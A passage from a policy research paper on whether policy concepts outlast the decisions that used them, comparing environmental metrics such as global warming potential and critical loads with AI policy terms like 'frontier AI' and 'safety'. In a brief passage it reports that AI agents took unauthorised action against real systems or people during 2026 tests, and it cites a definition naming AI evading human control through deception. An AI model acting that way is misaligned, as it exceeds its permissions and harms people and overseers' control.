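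Binding rules have also often come from elsewhere. About four fifths of the 144 public bodies in the study existed before they had any role in AI, and they tend to extend powers they already hold. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, for example, tells banks and other firms to report suspicions that involve generative AI or deepfakes through the same channel as other suspicious activity, which requires no theory of general-purpose AI. This pattern fits well with Daviter's argument that an organisation's remit determines what its staff look for. The drawback is that nobody may be responsible for reporting an AI failure that involves no fraud, data breach or interrupted service.

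A study of a single point in time can't show whether definitions move from guidance into law. The paper suggests repeating the study after a year, which would help, especially if the repeat compared the wording of new laws with that of earlier strategies. Many of today's definitions would need rewriting before they could work in law. For example, a regulator couldn't use a definition that only lists kinds of output to tell a dangerous model from a harmless one.

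California law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". The department must consider the scientific literature and widely accepted international standards. Bengio and colleagues found that training computation has become a less reliable guide to a model's abilities, which is relevant to a definition that rests on 10^26 operations. The department can only recommend a change, because legislators removed a provision that would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation.

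## What older scientific assessments show about how long concepts last

"General-purpose AI" first appeared in draft EU law five years ago, and the interim Safety Report came out in 2024, so it is too early to tell how long this vocabulary will last. Environmental policy has a longer record. Scientists have assessed acid rain and climate change for governments since the 1970s and 1980s, and treaties still use some of the concepts they promoted.

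### Influence on an issue and influence on a decision

In a 2006 book, a team of social scientists compared environmental assessments on subjects from climate change to water management. Clark, Mitchell and Cash explain in the opening chapter, *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, that the team at first counted an assessment as influential only if it led governments or others to change their policies or behaviour. Earlier research had shown that this would miss many of an assessment's effects, which could be indirect and slow, so the team also looked for changes in who took part in an issue, what they believed and wanted, which institutions they worked through, and how they framed the problem.

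The team concluded that assessments differ in the type as well as the amount of influence they have. In Maine and Hawaii, projections of climate change and sea-level rise had little direct effect on coastal policy, but contributed to slower changes in how both states dealt with the issue. This is close to what Weiss meant by conceptual use, and a researcher who looked only for decisions would have recorded it as a failure. In Zimbabwe, some farmers made instrumental use of rainfall forecasts, relying on them directly when they decided what to plant.

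In almost every case, the team found that influence came mainly from the process around the published report, in which scientists, officials and others argued, learned and got used to working together, rather than from the report itself. This is a problem for anyone who traces wording from document to document. *Information as Influence*, an earlier paper from the project by Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, found that an audience has to consider an assessment relevant, credible and fair before acting on it. A term might therefore last because officials trusted the people who used it, and might have disappeared if it had been in a report they distrusted.

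The 2006 study explored propositions without testing them, and it focused more on whether and how assessments had influence than on how long that influence lasted. Finding out how long concepts last requires following particular ones over time.

### Global warming potential

A government that wants to limit several greenhouse gases needs a way to add them together. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, offered one in its first report, in 1990. The relevant chapter, IPCC's *Radiative Forcing of Climate*, defines the global warming potential (GWP) of a gas by comparing it with carbon dioxide. Take one kilogram of each and add up the radiative forcing it causes, meaning the extra energy it traps, over a chosen number of years *H*. Then divide one total by the other:

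GWP(*H*) = ∫₀ᴴ *F*gas(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫₀ᴴ *F*CO₂(*t*) d*t*

Here *F*(*t*) is the forcing that remains *t* years after the release. Multiplying a quantity of gas by its GWP gives its "carbon dioxide equivalent".

The answer depends heavily on the time horizon, *H*. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC gave methane a GWP of 81.2 over 20 years and 27.9 over 100 years. Suppose a gas company can afford either to prevent 100 tonnes of methane leaks or to avoid emitting 5,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Over 20 years, the methane is equivalent to 8,120 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the company should fix the leaks. Over 100 years, it is equivalent to only 2,790 tonnes, so the company should cut carbon dioxide instead.

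Methane's forcing relative to carbon dioxide's falls as the period gets longer, because methane survives in the air for only about 12 years. It causes about four fifths of its 100-year forcing in the first 20 years, whereas carbon dioxide causes just over a quarter of its own.

The 1990 IPCC assessment presented global warming potential with obvious reluctance. It said there was "no universally accepted methodology" for combining the relevant factors, and that it had taken a simple approach partly to illustrate the difficulties. It calculated values for 20, 100 and 500 years, which for methane were 63, 21 and 9. It called these periods "candidates for discussion" and warned readers not to give them any special significance.

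The Intergovernmental Negotiating Committee's *Methodologies to calculate the contributions of different gases to climate change* (1993), a note for countries preparing to implement the UN climate convention, reported that scientists considered the work preliminary but that policymakers would soon need "agreed reference values that are simple to use". An annex reproduced the IPCC's 1992 list of the limitations of global warming potentials (GWPs), "some of which are very serious". The list was followed by advice to take great care when applying GWPs to policy.

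UNFCCC's official history, *Common metrics*, records that governments decided in 1995 that any country using GWPs should use the 100-year values, and could add another period. In 1997 the metric became part of a binding treaty, UNFCCC's *Kyoto Protocol*, which required industrialised countries to cut their combined emissions to at least 5 per cent below 1990 levels in 2008–2012 and set their individual limits in carbon dioxide equivalent. The 100-year values, one of three sets the IPCC had offered as candidates for discussion, now helped to determine whether a country had met its limit.

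Kyoto's second and last commitment period ended in 2020, but its metric, the 100-year global warming potential (GWP), remained in use. The Paris Agreement's reporting rules require it, and in 2022 governments agreed to use the same GWP values in all reporting under the climate convention by the end of 2024. The values have changed over time, with methane's rising from 21 in Kyoto's first period to 25 in its second and 28 under the Paris rules. Kyoto kept the older values in its first period even after the IPCC had updated them because, according to the Greenhouse Gas Management Institute's *What is a Global Warming Potential?*, changing them would have shifted countries' targets after they had started working toward them.

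### The criticism that GWP survived

One long-standing objection to GWP is that it measures trapped energy, not the temperature change most people care about. *Alternatives to the Global Warming Potential for Comparing Climate Impacts* (Shine, Fuglestvedt and colleagues, 2005) proposed comparing gases by their effect on temperature at a chosen date, a measure called global temperature potential (GTP). Keith Shine had helped originate GWP as leader of the 1990 chapter and was now looking for a replacement. The two measures differ greatly for short-lived gases. On the IPCC's latest figures, methane has a 100-year GWP of 27.9 but a 100-year GTP of only about 5.4, because most of the warming from a release of methane has faded a century later. A country with many cattle would therefore look much less responsible for climate change under GTP.

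A newer alternative, GWP*, treats a lasting change in the rate of methane emissions as equivalent to a single release of carbon dioxide. When methane emissions fall, the warming they cause also falls, but a running total of emissions converted with GWP keeps rising, as if methane were adding more warming. GWP* corrects this error. IPCC experts explained the problem to governments in UNFCCC's *In-session technical workshop on findings on emission metrics* (2023). They also pointed out that GWP* can make a large emitter look harmless because it counts only the change in emissions. If such an emitter reduces its methane by about 0.3 per cent a year, it causes no additional warming, but the Earth remains a good deal warmer than it would be if the emissions stopped.

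Other critics reject GWP altogether. *The Global Warming Potential is Inconsistent with the Physics of Climate Change* calls it "unphysical, unintuitive, arbitrary" and in some cases misleading.

Governments have officially accepted much of this. In 2011 their scientific advisory body acknowledged that GWPs "were not designed with a particular policy goal in mind" and that the 100-year version has limitations for short-lived gases. The 2022 UNFCCC decision lets countries report other metrics, such as GTP, as supplementary information, but they must still report GWP.

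The metric has a respectable scientific defence. At the 2023 workshop, the experts reported that plans using 100-year GWPs to limit warming to 2 °C or less cost only a few per cent more than the cheapest possible plans, "even if only accidentally so". But they also gave reasons for keeping the metric that had nothing to do with its quality. Many studies report only totals in carbon dioxide equivalent, so scientists often can't recover the figures for each gas and convert them to another metric. A net-zero promise would also mean a different amount of warming under another metric, so governments that changed the metric would have to renegotiate their targets too.

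The experts therefore distinguished between changing the values, which governments have done several times, and changing the concept, which they have not. Governments plan to discuss metrics again in 2027 and consider updating the values by 2028.

### Ecosystem services

The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, a UN-backed project involving more than 1,300 experts, ran from 2001 to 2005. It did more than any other assessment to spread the term "ecosystem services", meaning the benefits people obtain from ecosystems. It divided these benefits into provisioning services such as food and timber, regulating services such as flood control, cultural services such as recreation, and supporting services such as soil formation, on which the others depend. Its best-known finding was that people were degrading or overusing about 60 per cent of the services it examined.

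The idea predates the assessment. Ecologists had used the phrase since the early 1980s, and Costa Rica's 1996 forestry law already provided for paying landowners for "environmental services". The organisers settled on the frame before they had any results. In a list of assessments drawn up while the work was under way, Clark and colleagues gave its scope as "Ecosystems—goods and services".

Governments used the concept most clearly in the Aichi Biodiversity Targets, which they agreed in Japan in 2010. Target 14 was to restore and safeguard, by 2020, ecosystems that provide essential services. In 2020 a UN review concluded that the world had not fully met any of the 20 targets. The concept remained in use, and in 2021 the UN Statistical Commission adopted a standard for ecosystem accounting, under which statisticians record the services that forests, wetlands and other ecosystems supply, much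 as they record the output of factories. The commission was more cautious about pricing these services, and did not give the standard's chapters on money the same status as the rest.

In 2012 governments set up the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) as a permanent successor to the Millennium Assessment. Six years later, Sandra Díaz and other IPBES experts argued in *Science* for the term "nature's contributions to people" instead of "ecosystem services". They thought that work on ecosystem services had relied too much on ecology and economics and had left out other ways of understanding nature, including those of indigenous peoples. For example, a river that a community regards as an ancestor doesn't fit easily on a list of services. The new term also covers harmful contributions, such as disease.

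Leon Braat, who edited the journal *Ecosystem Services*, replied that researchers in his field had studied culture and local knowledge for years. The Millennium Assessment's category for cultural services supports his reply, but it does not address Díaz's objection that the whole scheme describes nature as a supplier and people as its customers.

The biodiversity framework that governments adopted in Montreal in 2022 aims to restore and enhance "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". Putting the newer term first and including the older one under it probably let negotiators avoid choosing. National statisticians still work with ecosystem services, and IPBES still has the phrase in its name. Although IPBES has official backing and writes for many of the same governments, it has so far added a rival term without removing the original.

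### Critical loads

In 1979, European and North American countries signed a convention on air pollution that crosses borders. Their first agreement on sulphur, in 1985, required each participating country to cut its emissions, or the amount that drifted across its borders, by 30 per cent. The rule was simple but took no account of where the acid rain fell. Soil over limestone can neutralise a lot of acid, while thin soil over granite, common in Scandinavia, can neutralise very little.

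In the 1980s, scientists working with the convention developed the idea of a *critical load*, the amount of pollution that an ecosystem can receive without significant harm, according to present knowledge. If a forest can tolerate 500 units of acid per hectare each year and receives 1,000, the excess is 500 units. Negotiators preparing a second agreement on sulphur started from the aim of closing each such gap across Europe by 60 per cent. For this forest, that would mean cutting the acid by 300 units, to 700. A computer model then calculated which countries' emissions reached which ecosystems and where cuts would be cheapest.

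The resulting protocol of 1994 gave countries very different targets. Sweden promised to cut its sulphur emissions by 80 per cent from 1980 levels by 2000, and Spain by 35 per cent. The protocol's final deadlines passed in 2010. By then the critical load had become part of a broader agreement, the Gothenburg Protocol of 1999. That agreement covers nitrogen oxides, ammonia and volatile organic compounds as well as sulphur, and it came into force in 2005, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission asks EU Council for authorisation to renegotiate Protocol*.

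Staying within critical loads is still the Gothenburg Protocol's long-term objective for ecosystems. In 2022, the parties' review found that present commitments would not achieve it, according to a text reproduced by Chemycal, a news service on chemicals policy. The countries are now revising the protocol, and in December 2025 they agreed on frameworks to halve the effects on health and ecosystems by 2040, according to AirClim's *Air Convention advances Gothenburg Protocol revision*. A target of no exceedances by 2100 had come up in talks three months earlier, as the industry newsletter ESIG's *Air Quality* reported. The convention's governing body next meets on 7–10 December 2026, according to the United Nations' *Session Program*.

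A permanent centre maintains the concept. According to Germany's environment agency, Umweltbundesamt (2026), it updates the methods, collects data from national offices and maps where pollution exceeds the critical loads. The revision of the protocol strongly influenced the centre's work in 2023–2025. A critical load indicates how much pollution is too much in the long run, but not how quickly a damaged lake would recover if the pollution fell. ICP M&M's *2025 ICP MM Annual Report* (2025) therefore describes work on a complementary concept, the "target load", which is the level of pollution that would allow recovery by a chosen year. Because the newer concept fills a gap in the older one, the two can be used together.

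### Why did these concepts last?

| Concept | Decision that used it | Final deadline of its targets | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global warming potential | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 2020 | Required for reporting under the Paris Agreement |
| Ecosystem services | Aichi targets, 2010 | 2020 | Part of UN accounting standards; shares a place with its rival in biodiversity policy |
| Critical loads | Second sulphur protocol, 1994 | 2010 | Used in the Gothenburg Protocol and its revision |

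All three concepts outlasted the targets in the table, but this is weak evidence of durability because governments set end dates for the targets, while concepts have none. The decisions may also have had effects that continued after their deadlines. For example, a power station that fitted equipment to remove sulphur in the 1990s did not take it out in 2010. Stronger evidence would be a concept that survived the repeal of a law that depended on it, or a government that wanted to get rid of it, but none of these cases shows that.

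Being part of accounting rules seems to have mattered most for GWP. Every country's reported emissions total, net-zero targets and a large body of research now depend on the metric, so replacing what began as a provisional choice would mean redoing much of this work. Accounting can't explain the early survival of ecosystem services as a concept, because the UN accounting standard came 16 years after the Millennium Assessment. Critical loads help governments decide how far to cut emissions, but countries commit to emissions targets, which they can meet while some of their forests still receive too much acid.

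The idea that concepts last because a standing body repeats them fits two of the cases well. The IPCC has recalculated GWPs in report after report, and the air pollution convention has a centre whose job is to maintain critical loads. The idea fits ecosystem services less well. The Millennium Assessment ended in 2005 and its permanent successor did not exist until 2012, yet researchers, conservation groups and governments kept using the term. The successor then promoted a competing term, which suggests that a standing body can weaken a concept as well as preserve it.

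GWP benefited early on from having no rival. According to a presentation published by the UNFCCC (2014), the IPCC pursued no alternative metric in its second and third reports, and in its fourth, in 2007, it discussed GTP without giving any values for it. A negotiator who disliked GWP in 1997 therefore had no ready alternative. Clark and colleagues tentatively suggested that an assessment's influence depends on the "informational competition" it faces, and this case supports their suggestion. By the time the IPCC published values for GTP in 2013, the Kyoto rules were 16 years old, and a new metric would have had to be enough of an improvement to justify switching.

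Scientists can also update the contents of all three concepts without asking governments to learn a new idea, which may matter as much. They can revise methane's GWP, redraw a map of critical loads or add a service to a list, and officials can keep using the same term. The IPCC's *Global Warming Potentials and Other Metrics for Comparing Different Emissions* (2007) describes such a metric as a tool that lets countries and companies choose their own mix of cuts by substituting one gas for another. Officials can use GWP every day without understanding the integral behind it, and most probably never think about it. That makes GWP durable, but its influence is shallower than the kind Weiss described when she wrote about research changing how people see a problem.

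### The concepts that disappeared

A serious weakness of these explanations is that they all come from concepts that survived. Researchers write histories of GWP because people still use it, and few would study a forgotten term in such depth.

Studying only the concepts that lasted can be misleading. Suppose assessments promoted 100 concepts, governments wrote 90 of them into accounting rules, and one in ten lasted whether or not it was in the rules. Nine of the ten survivors would be in the rules, so anyone who looked only at them would conclude that the rules had preserved them, even though the rules had made no difference. To tell whether the rules mattered, one would also need to know how many of the forgotten concepts had been in them.

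Some of the values in the 1990 chapter on GWP did not last. The chapter gave values for gases that warm the planet indirectly, including a 100-year GWP of 40 for nitrogen oxides. Two years later the IPCC said that the uncertainties in its indirect values were "so large that their use can no longer be recommended". The Kyoto Protocol's list of gases left out nitrogen oxides. The scientists withdrew these values before any treaty depended on them, and withdrawing them would have been much harder by 1998.

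A better example of a concept that policy dropped is a speed limit for global warming. In 1985 scientists met in Villach, Austria, for an assessment that, according to Clark and colleagues, transformed the climate issue where earlier ones had failed. UN agencies and the International Council of Scientific Unions then formed an Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases. In 1990 a report for this group, *Targets and Indicators of Climatic Change*, proposed limiting warming to 0.1 °C per decade, because many ecosystems might not adapt to anything faster. It also proposed ceilings of 1 °C and 2 °C on total warming since pre-industrial times. The report came closer to giving policy advice than the IPCC did.

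The 2 °C ceiling became famous. European Union ministers adopted it in 1996, and the Paris Agreement includes a version of it. Neither the ministers' decision nor the agreement includes the speed limit on warming. The closest treaty language is a line in the 1992 climate convention about stabilising greenhouse gases soon enough for ecosystems to adapt naturally, which gives no number. The idea still comes up occasionally. At the 2023 workshop on metrics, a participant noted that warming had reached 0.2 °C per decade and asked what this implied for the choice of metric. The experts' recorded answer addressed only the other part of his question, which was about updating the values.

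Both limits came from the same report, so its authors' reputation can't explain why only one lasted. Support from a standing body can't explain it either, because the advisory group faded away once the IPCC had taken over its role, and the IPCC recommended neither limit. The 2 °C ceiling had a political sponsor early on, and it was also easier for governments to accept. Warming was already close to or above 0.1 °C per decade in the 1990s, so a government that accepted that rate as a limit would have had to admit almost at once that the world was exceeding it, whereas 2 °C was still decades away.

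## Whether AI policy terms have outlasted the decisions that used them

In AI policy, unlike in the environmental cases, a new government revoked its predecessor's main decision and disliked some of the vocabulary that went with it. Donald Trump returned to the US presidency on 20 January 2025, nine days before the first full edition of the Safety Report came out. If concepts outlast decisions, some of the terms in use before he returned should have survived the change. Four are worth following: "dual-use foundation model", "frontier AI", "general-purpose AI" and plain "safety".

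### "Dual-use foundation model"

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It introduced the term "dual-use foundation model" for a large, broadly trained model that is good, or could easily be modified to be good, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. Aspen Digital quotes the order's three examples: helping non-experts get chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. "Dual-use" was already a common label in security policy, for example for nuclear technology.

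The order made companies report on such models to the government. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order also set a provisional numerical test, to apply until the Department of Commerce wrote a better one. A model counted if its training took more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as he later confirmed to Congress in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). The term lasted a little longer in documents already under way. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, had published a draft of *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* five days before the revocation and took comments on it until 15 March. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards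 and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, which tracks the draft, lists no final version. A Commerce Department rule of 15 January 2025 restricted exports of the weights of some "dual-use AI models", but in May the department announced that it was rescinding the rule, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2025).

Aspen Digital writes that the dual-use framing has persisted in Commerce proposals and NIST guidance since the revocation. The draft guidelines and the export rule are weak evidence of this, because officials wrote both before Trump took office.

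A better test came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed his own order on the most capable models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Neither "dual-use foundation model" nor "safety" appears in it. The new term is "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using classified tests of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. The order rules out compulsory licensing, but developers may voluntarily give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners.

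The law firm Pillsbury (2026) described the order as "innovation-first" and voluntary, while Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) called it the administration's "most significant step toward federal oversight" of AI. Both descriptions are accurate but emphasise different parts of the order. The government had dropped Biden's term and his reporting duty, and about 16 months later it returned to a narrower version of his idea, that a few models need special attention because they could harm national security.

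Two parts of the old definition have lasted better than its name. The first is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which was also in California's vetoed SB 1047 and is now in the laws of California and New York, even though Biden's order was revoked. The second is the order's set of three examples, which resemble the three conditions in California's definition of "catastrophic risk" and appear in the same sequence. Biden's order came out more than six months before the interim Safety Report, so the assessments can't be the only reason those dangers are in state law.

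"Foundation model" has also stayed in use without "dual-use" in front of it. Both states use it, and so does the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in March 2026.

### "Frontier AI"

Of the four terms, "frontier" has lasted best. After governments used it in the Bletchley Declaration, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. They promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks before the Paris summit in February 2025. Nobody revoked these promises, and California later required large developers to have such frameworks.

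The Trump administration also uses the word "frontier". *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan* (Bullock, 2025) praised the plan's section on testing frontier models for national security risks. According to ML Strategies, a Republican and a Democrat in the House of Representatives released a 269-page draft of a federal AI law in June 2026, and its first title is "Frontier AI Governance". Tech Policy Press (2026) reports that the draft would require the top developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits twice a year and report critical incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. It would also override state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it, California's and New York's decisions could lapse while the term "frontier" remained in federal law.

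The change of government ended the use of "dual-use foundation model" but not of "frontier". One likely reason is that British officials, AI companies and Californian legislators all used "frontier", so dropping it would not have repudiated Biden. The word is also flattering to companies and to a government that wants American technology to lead the world, while "dual-use" brings export controls to mind.

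The Safety Report contributed little to the success of "frontier", since it favored "general-purpose AI". A term can evidently last without being an assessment's preferred term.

### "General-purpose AI"

The EU's amendment of its AI Act is only a weak test of whether this term can outlast the decision that used it, because that decision still stands. "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those duties belong to the older, purpose-based part of the Act. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun to apply in August 2025.

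Schwab and colleagues summarise an argument by policy analyst Anton Leicht that the Act has faltered and that political support for enforcing it against frontier developers is fragile. If he is right, legislators might weaken the duties for general-purpose models next.

The term might survive even then if companies had built it into their own procedures. Schwab and colleagues describe two views on this. In the first, a company can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents only for Europe, so the EU's vocabulary may stay there. In the second, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice apply to the model itself, so a company that signs the Code will find it cheaper to follow it worldwide. The second view is more plausible for safety training than for paperwork, which is where definitions are mostly used.

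The European Commission can also change what the term covers without amending the Act. Its 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models is only guidance, which Aspen Digital notes is far easier to revise than legislation. The term could then last as "global warming potential" has, keeping its name while its numbers are revised.

### "Safety" in official names

The word "safety" has fared much worse in the names of official bodies and meetings.

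| Body or event | Name with "safety" | Later name | Date of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summits | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley) | AI Seoul Summit; AI Action Summit (Paris); AI Impact Summit (New Delhi) | May 2024 |
| British institute | AI Safety Institute | AI Security Institute | February 2025 |
| American institute | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | June 2025 |
| International network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | December 2025 |
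| NIST's research consortium | AI Safety Institute Consortium | Artificial Intelligence Consortium | May 2026 |

The best-known attack on the word "safety" came from US Vice President JD Vance at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," he began, adding that this had been the title of the conference a couple of years before. He had come to talk about "AI opportunity", Reuters reported. He also refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market R Street Institute, praised him for rejecting regulation based on the precautionary principle.

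Three days later, Britain renamed its institute. The timing makes American influence look likely, but the word "Safety" was already disappearing from summit titles. The Seoul summit left it out while Biden was president, and France chose "Action" before the American election.

In the UK government's press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute's work "won't change". But the release also announced a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, saw a turn towards defence and national security.

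Ten days after the announcement, Kyle explained the new name to Parliament. His statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), cited the Safety Report by name for its warning that risks may come from the models themselves as well as from malicious people who misuse them. This is close to the report's distinction between malicious use and malfunctions, but Kyle left out systemic risks, as California's legislators did seven months later. He was thus using the report's ideas to justify the institute's work while removing "safety" from its name. Since he had already decided on the name, this could be symbolic use, but he did credit the report with a specific idea.

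The American change was more abrupt. On 29 May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported a plan to rename the institute but keep the word "safety". Five days later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced a name without it. Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations".

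Observers disagreed about how much had changed besides the name. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the "continuation of the Institute's core mission". Carvao (2025) saw a shift from long-term risks and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. Both views have some support. The centre still tests models, but the U.S. Department of Commerce told it to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Those examples don't include loss of control, and "demonstrable" favours risks with good evidence, for which the evidence dilemma hardly arises.

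The international network began in November 2024, when its ten members declared that they aimed "to advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). A year later they gave it a new name that refers to measurement. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* still listed all ten members, including the United States, which the neutral name may have helped to keep in the network. The members have since met in Seoul to work on shared evaluation methods.

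NIST's consortium also changed its name. Officials said the new name reflected its wider goals, including innovation and adoption (The National, 2026). According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, much of the earlier work will continue, and a group on chemical and biological security is restarting.

### Did the incidents of 2026 bring "safety" back?

In July 2026, according to Schwab and colleagues, the British institute and two developers each disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. The disclosures brought back AI safety as a subject more than as a name, since this is plainly safety research whatever the institute is called.

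The word "safety" has partly recovered in legislation. The federal draft of June 2026 would require "safety frameworks", and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act takes effect in January 2027. But two prominent proposals from the autumn omit it from their titles. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September, according to "Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI..." (Reason, November 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined his own legislation in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026).

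The official names have not changed back. Britain's institute was still called the AI Security Institute in December 2026. In the United States, a bill that the House Science Committee (2026) released in June would create a "Center for AI Security and Innovation". Its drafters evidently considered "security" a less risky word than "safety".

### Sorting the cases

| | Word still in official use | Word dropped |
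|---|---|---|
| **Decision still stands** | "General-purpose AI" in the EU's AI Act; "frontier AI" in the Seoul commitments | "Safety" in the names of institutes, a network and summits that all continued |
| **Decision reversed** | "Foundation model", after Trump revoked Biden's order | "Dual-use foundation model", after the same revocation |

Only one case, "foundation model", supports the view that concepts outlast the decisions that use them, and it is weak evidence. The term was already two years old when Biden's officials borrowed it, and many people outside government used it. "Frontier" is arguably a second case, since the word was in the full title of SB 1047 and survived the veto, but the vetoed bill never took effect.

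The "safety" cases are the opposite of what the claim predicts. The decisions to test advanced models and hold summits remained in effect after officials stopped using the word to describe them.

None of the Safety Report's three pieces of wording is in the bottom row. "General-purpose AI" is in a law that is still in force, and no government is known to have reversed a decision that depended on the three risk headings or the evidence dilemma. There is therefore no evidence yet on whether the assessments' own vocabulary would survive a reversal.

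The sorting also depends on how broadly one describes a decision. Trump reversed Biden's decision if it was to make companies report on large models. But a broader description is that the federal government should examine the strongest models for threats to national security, and that decision lapsed and partly returned in June 2026. On that description, "dual-use foundation model" would belong in the upper right, next to "safety".

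### Do concepts persist, or do words follow power?

Some evidence supports the view that concepts persist even when their names change. The 10^26 threshold, the three dangers in Biden's order and the practice of testing models for dangerous abilities all survived under a Republican government, although the party's 2024 platform had called the order "dangerous" and promised to repeal it.

However, this persistence may have little to do with earlier concepts. An official who saw an AI model find hundreds of software flaws in 2026 would want a category for such models even if she had never heard of Biden's order, so the two orders could be similar because of the technology. The threshold is better evidence that one order borrowed from the other, because nothing in the technology favors 10^26 over, say, 3 × 10^25.

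The other reading is that words change with political power and events. The names are strong evidence for this. "Safety" disappeared from the planned American title in five days, and no new research on AI can explain that. If this reading is right, another government could restore the word just as quickly.

Each reading seems to be right about a different kind of wording. Politicians choose the names of institutes and summits partly to show whose side they are on, so a new government has a reason to change them. Few voters have an opinion about a training threshold or the phrase "general-purpose AI". Some terms like these may last because they are too dull for anyone to attack, even though Carvao argues that language is "never neutral" in AI governance.

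This explanation was made to fit a handful of cases that aren't independent. Trump's election led to the end of "dual-use foundation model" and to both American renamings, and it probably influenced the changes to the British institute and the international network. Because these five changes share one main cause, they are closer to one observation than to five. Three years is also short compared with Weiss's estimate of five to ten.

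No one can tell whether "general-purpose AI" would last if the Safety Report didn't repeat it in each edition. The UN Panel also uses the term, but this isn't independent evidence that it has lasted, because Bengio leads both efforts.

### A better test

To separate these causes, a study would need many more documents and a list of terms that researchers chose before they knew which ones had lasted. Two existing collections would be a good start. AGORA, which has an entry for the *2025 AI Action Plan*, sorts AI laws and policies by theme and covers the United States. Schwab and colleagues have openly deposited the documents and definitions from their twenty jurisdictions. Ministers' speeches and press releases would also help, since they probably reflect changes in fashion sooner than laws do. The study should exclude the assessments themselves and any page that only summarises them.

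The document collection should start in January 2021, before the Commission proposed the AI Act. A first analysis could follow in 2029 and a final one in 2034. These dates mark the two ends of Weiss's range, counted from the interim report.

Each piece of the Safety Report's wording needs comparison terms that the report didn't promote as strongly:

- "general-purpose AI" against "foundation model" and "frontier AI";
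- malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks against misuse, accidents and structural risks;
- "evidence dilemma" against "precautionary principle" and "Collingridge dilemma".

Suppose, using invented figures, that "general-purpose AI" appears in 10% of documents in the year before an edition and 16% in the year after, while "foundation model", the comparison term, rises from 10% to 14%. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the edition would appear to account for a rise of six percentage points. Subtracting the four-point rise in the comparison term leaves two points.

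This calculation assumes that the two terms would otherwise have risen together, which researchers could check against the years before 2024. It also counts the same switch twice if the edition persuades drafters to replace "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI", because one term falls as the other rises. The study therefore also needs a comparison term that drafters wouldn't replace with "general-purpose AI", such as "facial recognition".

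Counting words would not be enough, so people who don't know the study's hypothesis should also record which models each document covers, which dangers it names and who has to act. In the 2025 version of their guide for developers, Barrett and colleagues replaced most mentions of "general purpose AI systems" with "GPAI/foundation models", mainly to put more emphasis on models than on the products built from them. A word count would show the new term but not the reason for it. It would also miss that Biden's order and Trump's 2026 order single out similar models, because Trump's order does not use Biden's term.

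The 2026 Safety Report dropped copyright but kept the labour market, so researchers could use it to test the effect of repetition. The UN Panel also mentions copyright only in passing. If repetition keeps a risk on governments' lists, copyright should fade from their documents faster than the labour market after February 2026. Researchers would have to allow for lawsuits over training data, which might keep copyright in the news regardless.

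Changes in political control at different times could show how political power affects official vocabulary. Chile's government changed in March 2026, for example, and control of the US Congress changes in January 2027. If vocabulary depends on who holds power, it should shift within months of each change and stay fairly steady in countries without one. The analysis would also include the dates of major incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, because an incident affects many countries at once, while an election mainly affects one.

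Separating the assessments' influence from Bengio's own will take longer. The UN Panel's members serve three-year terms, so a new group could take over in 2029. If that group had a different leader and few members who had worked on the Safety Report, its wording would be much better evidence about the assessments' influence than the wording of the Panel's first report.
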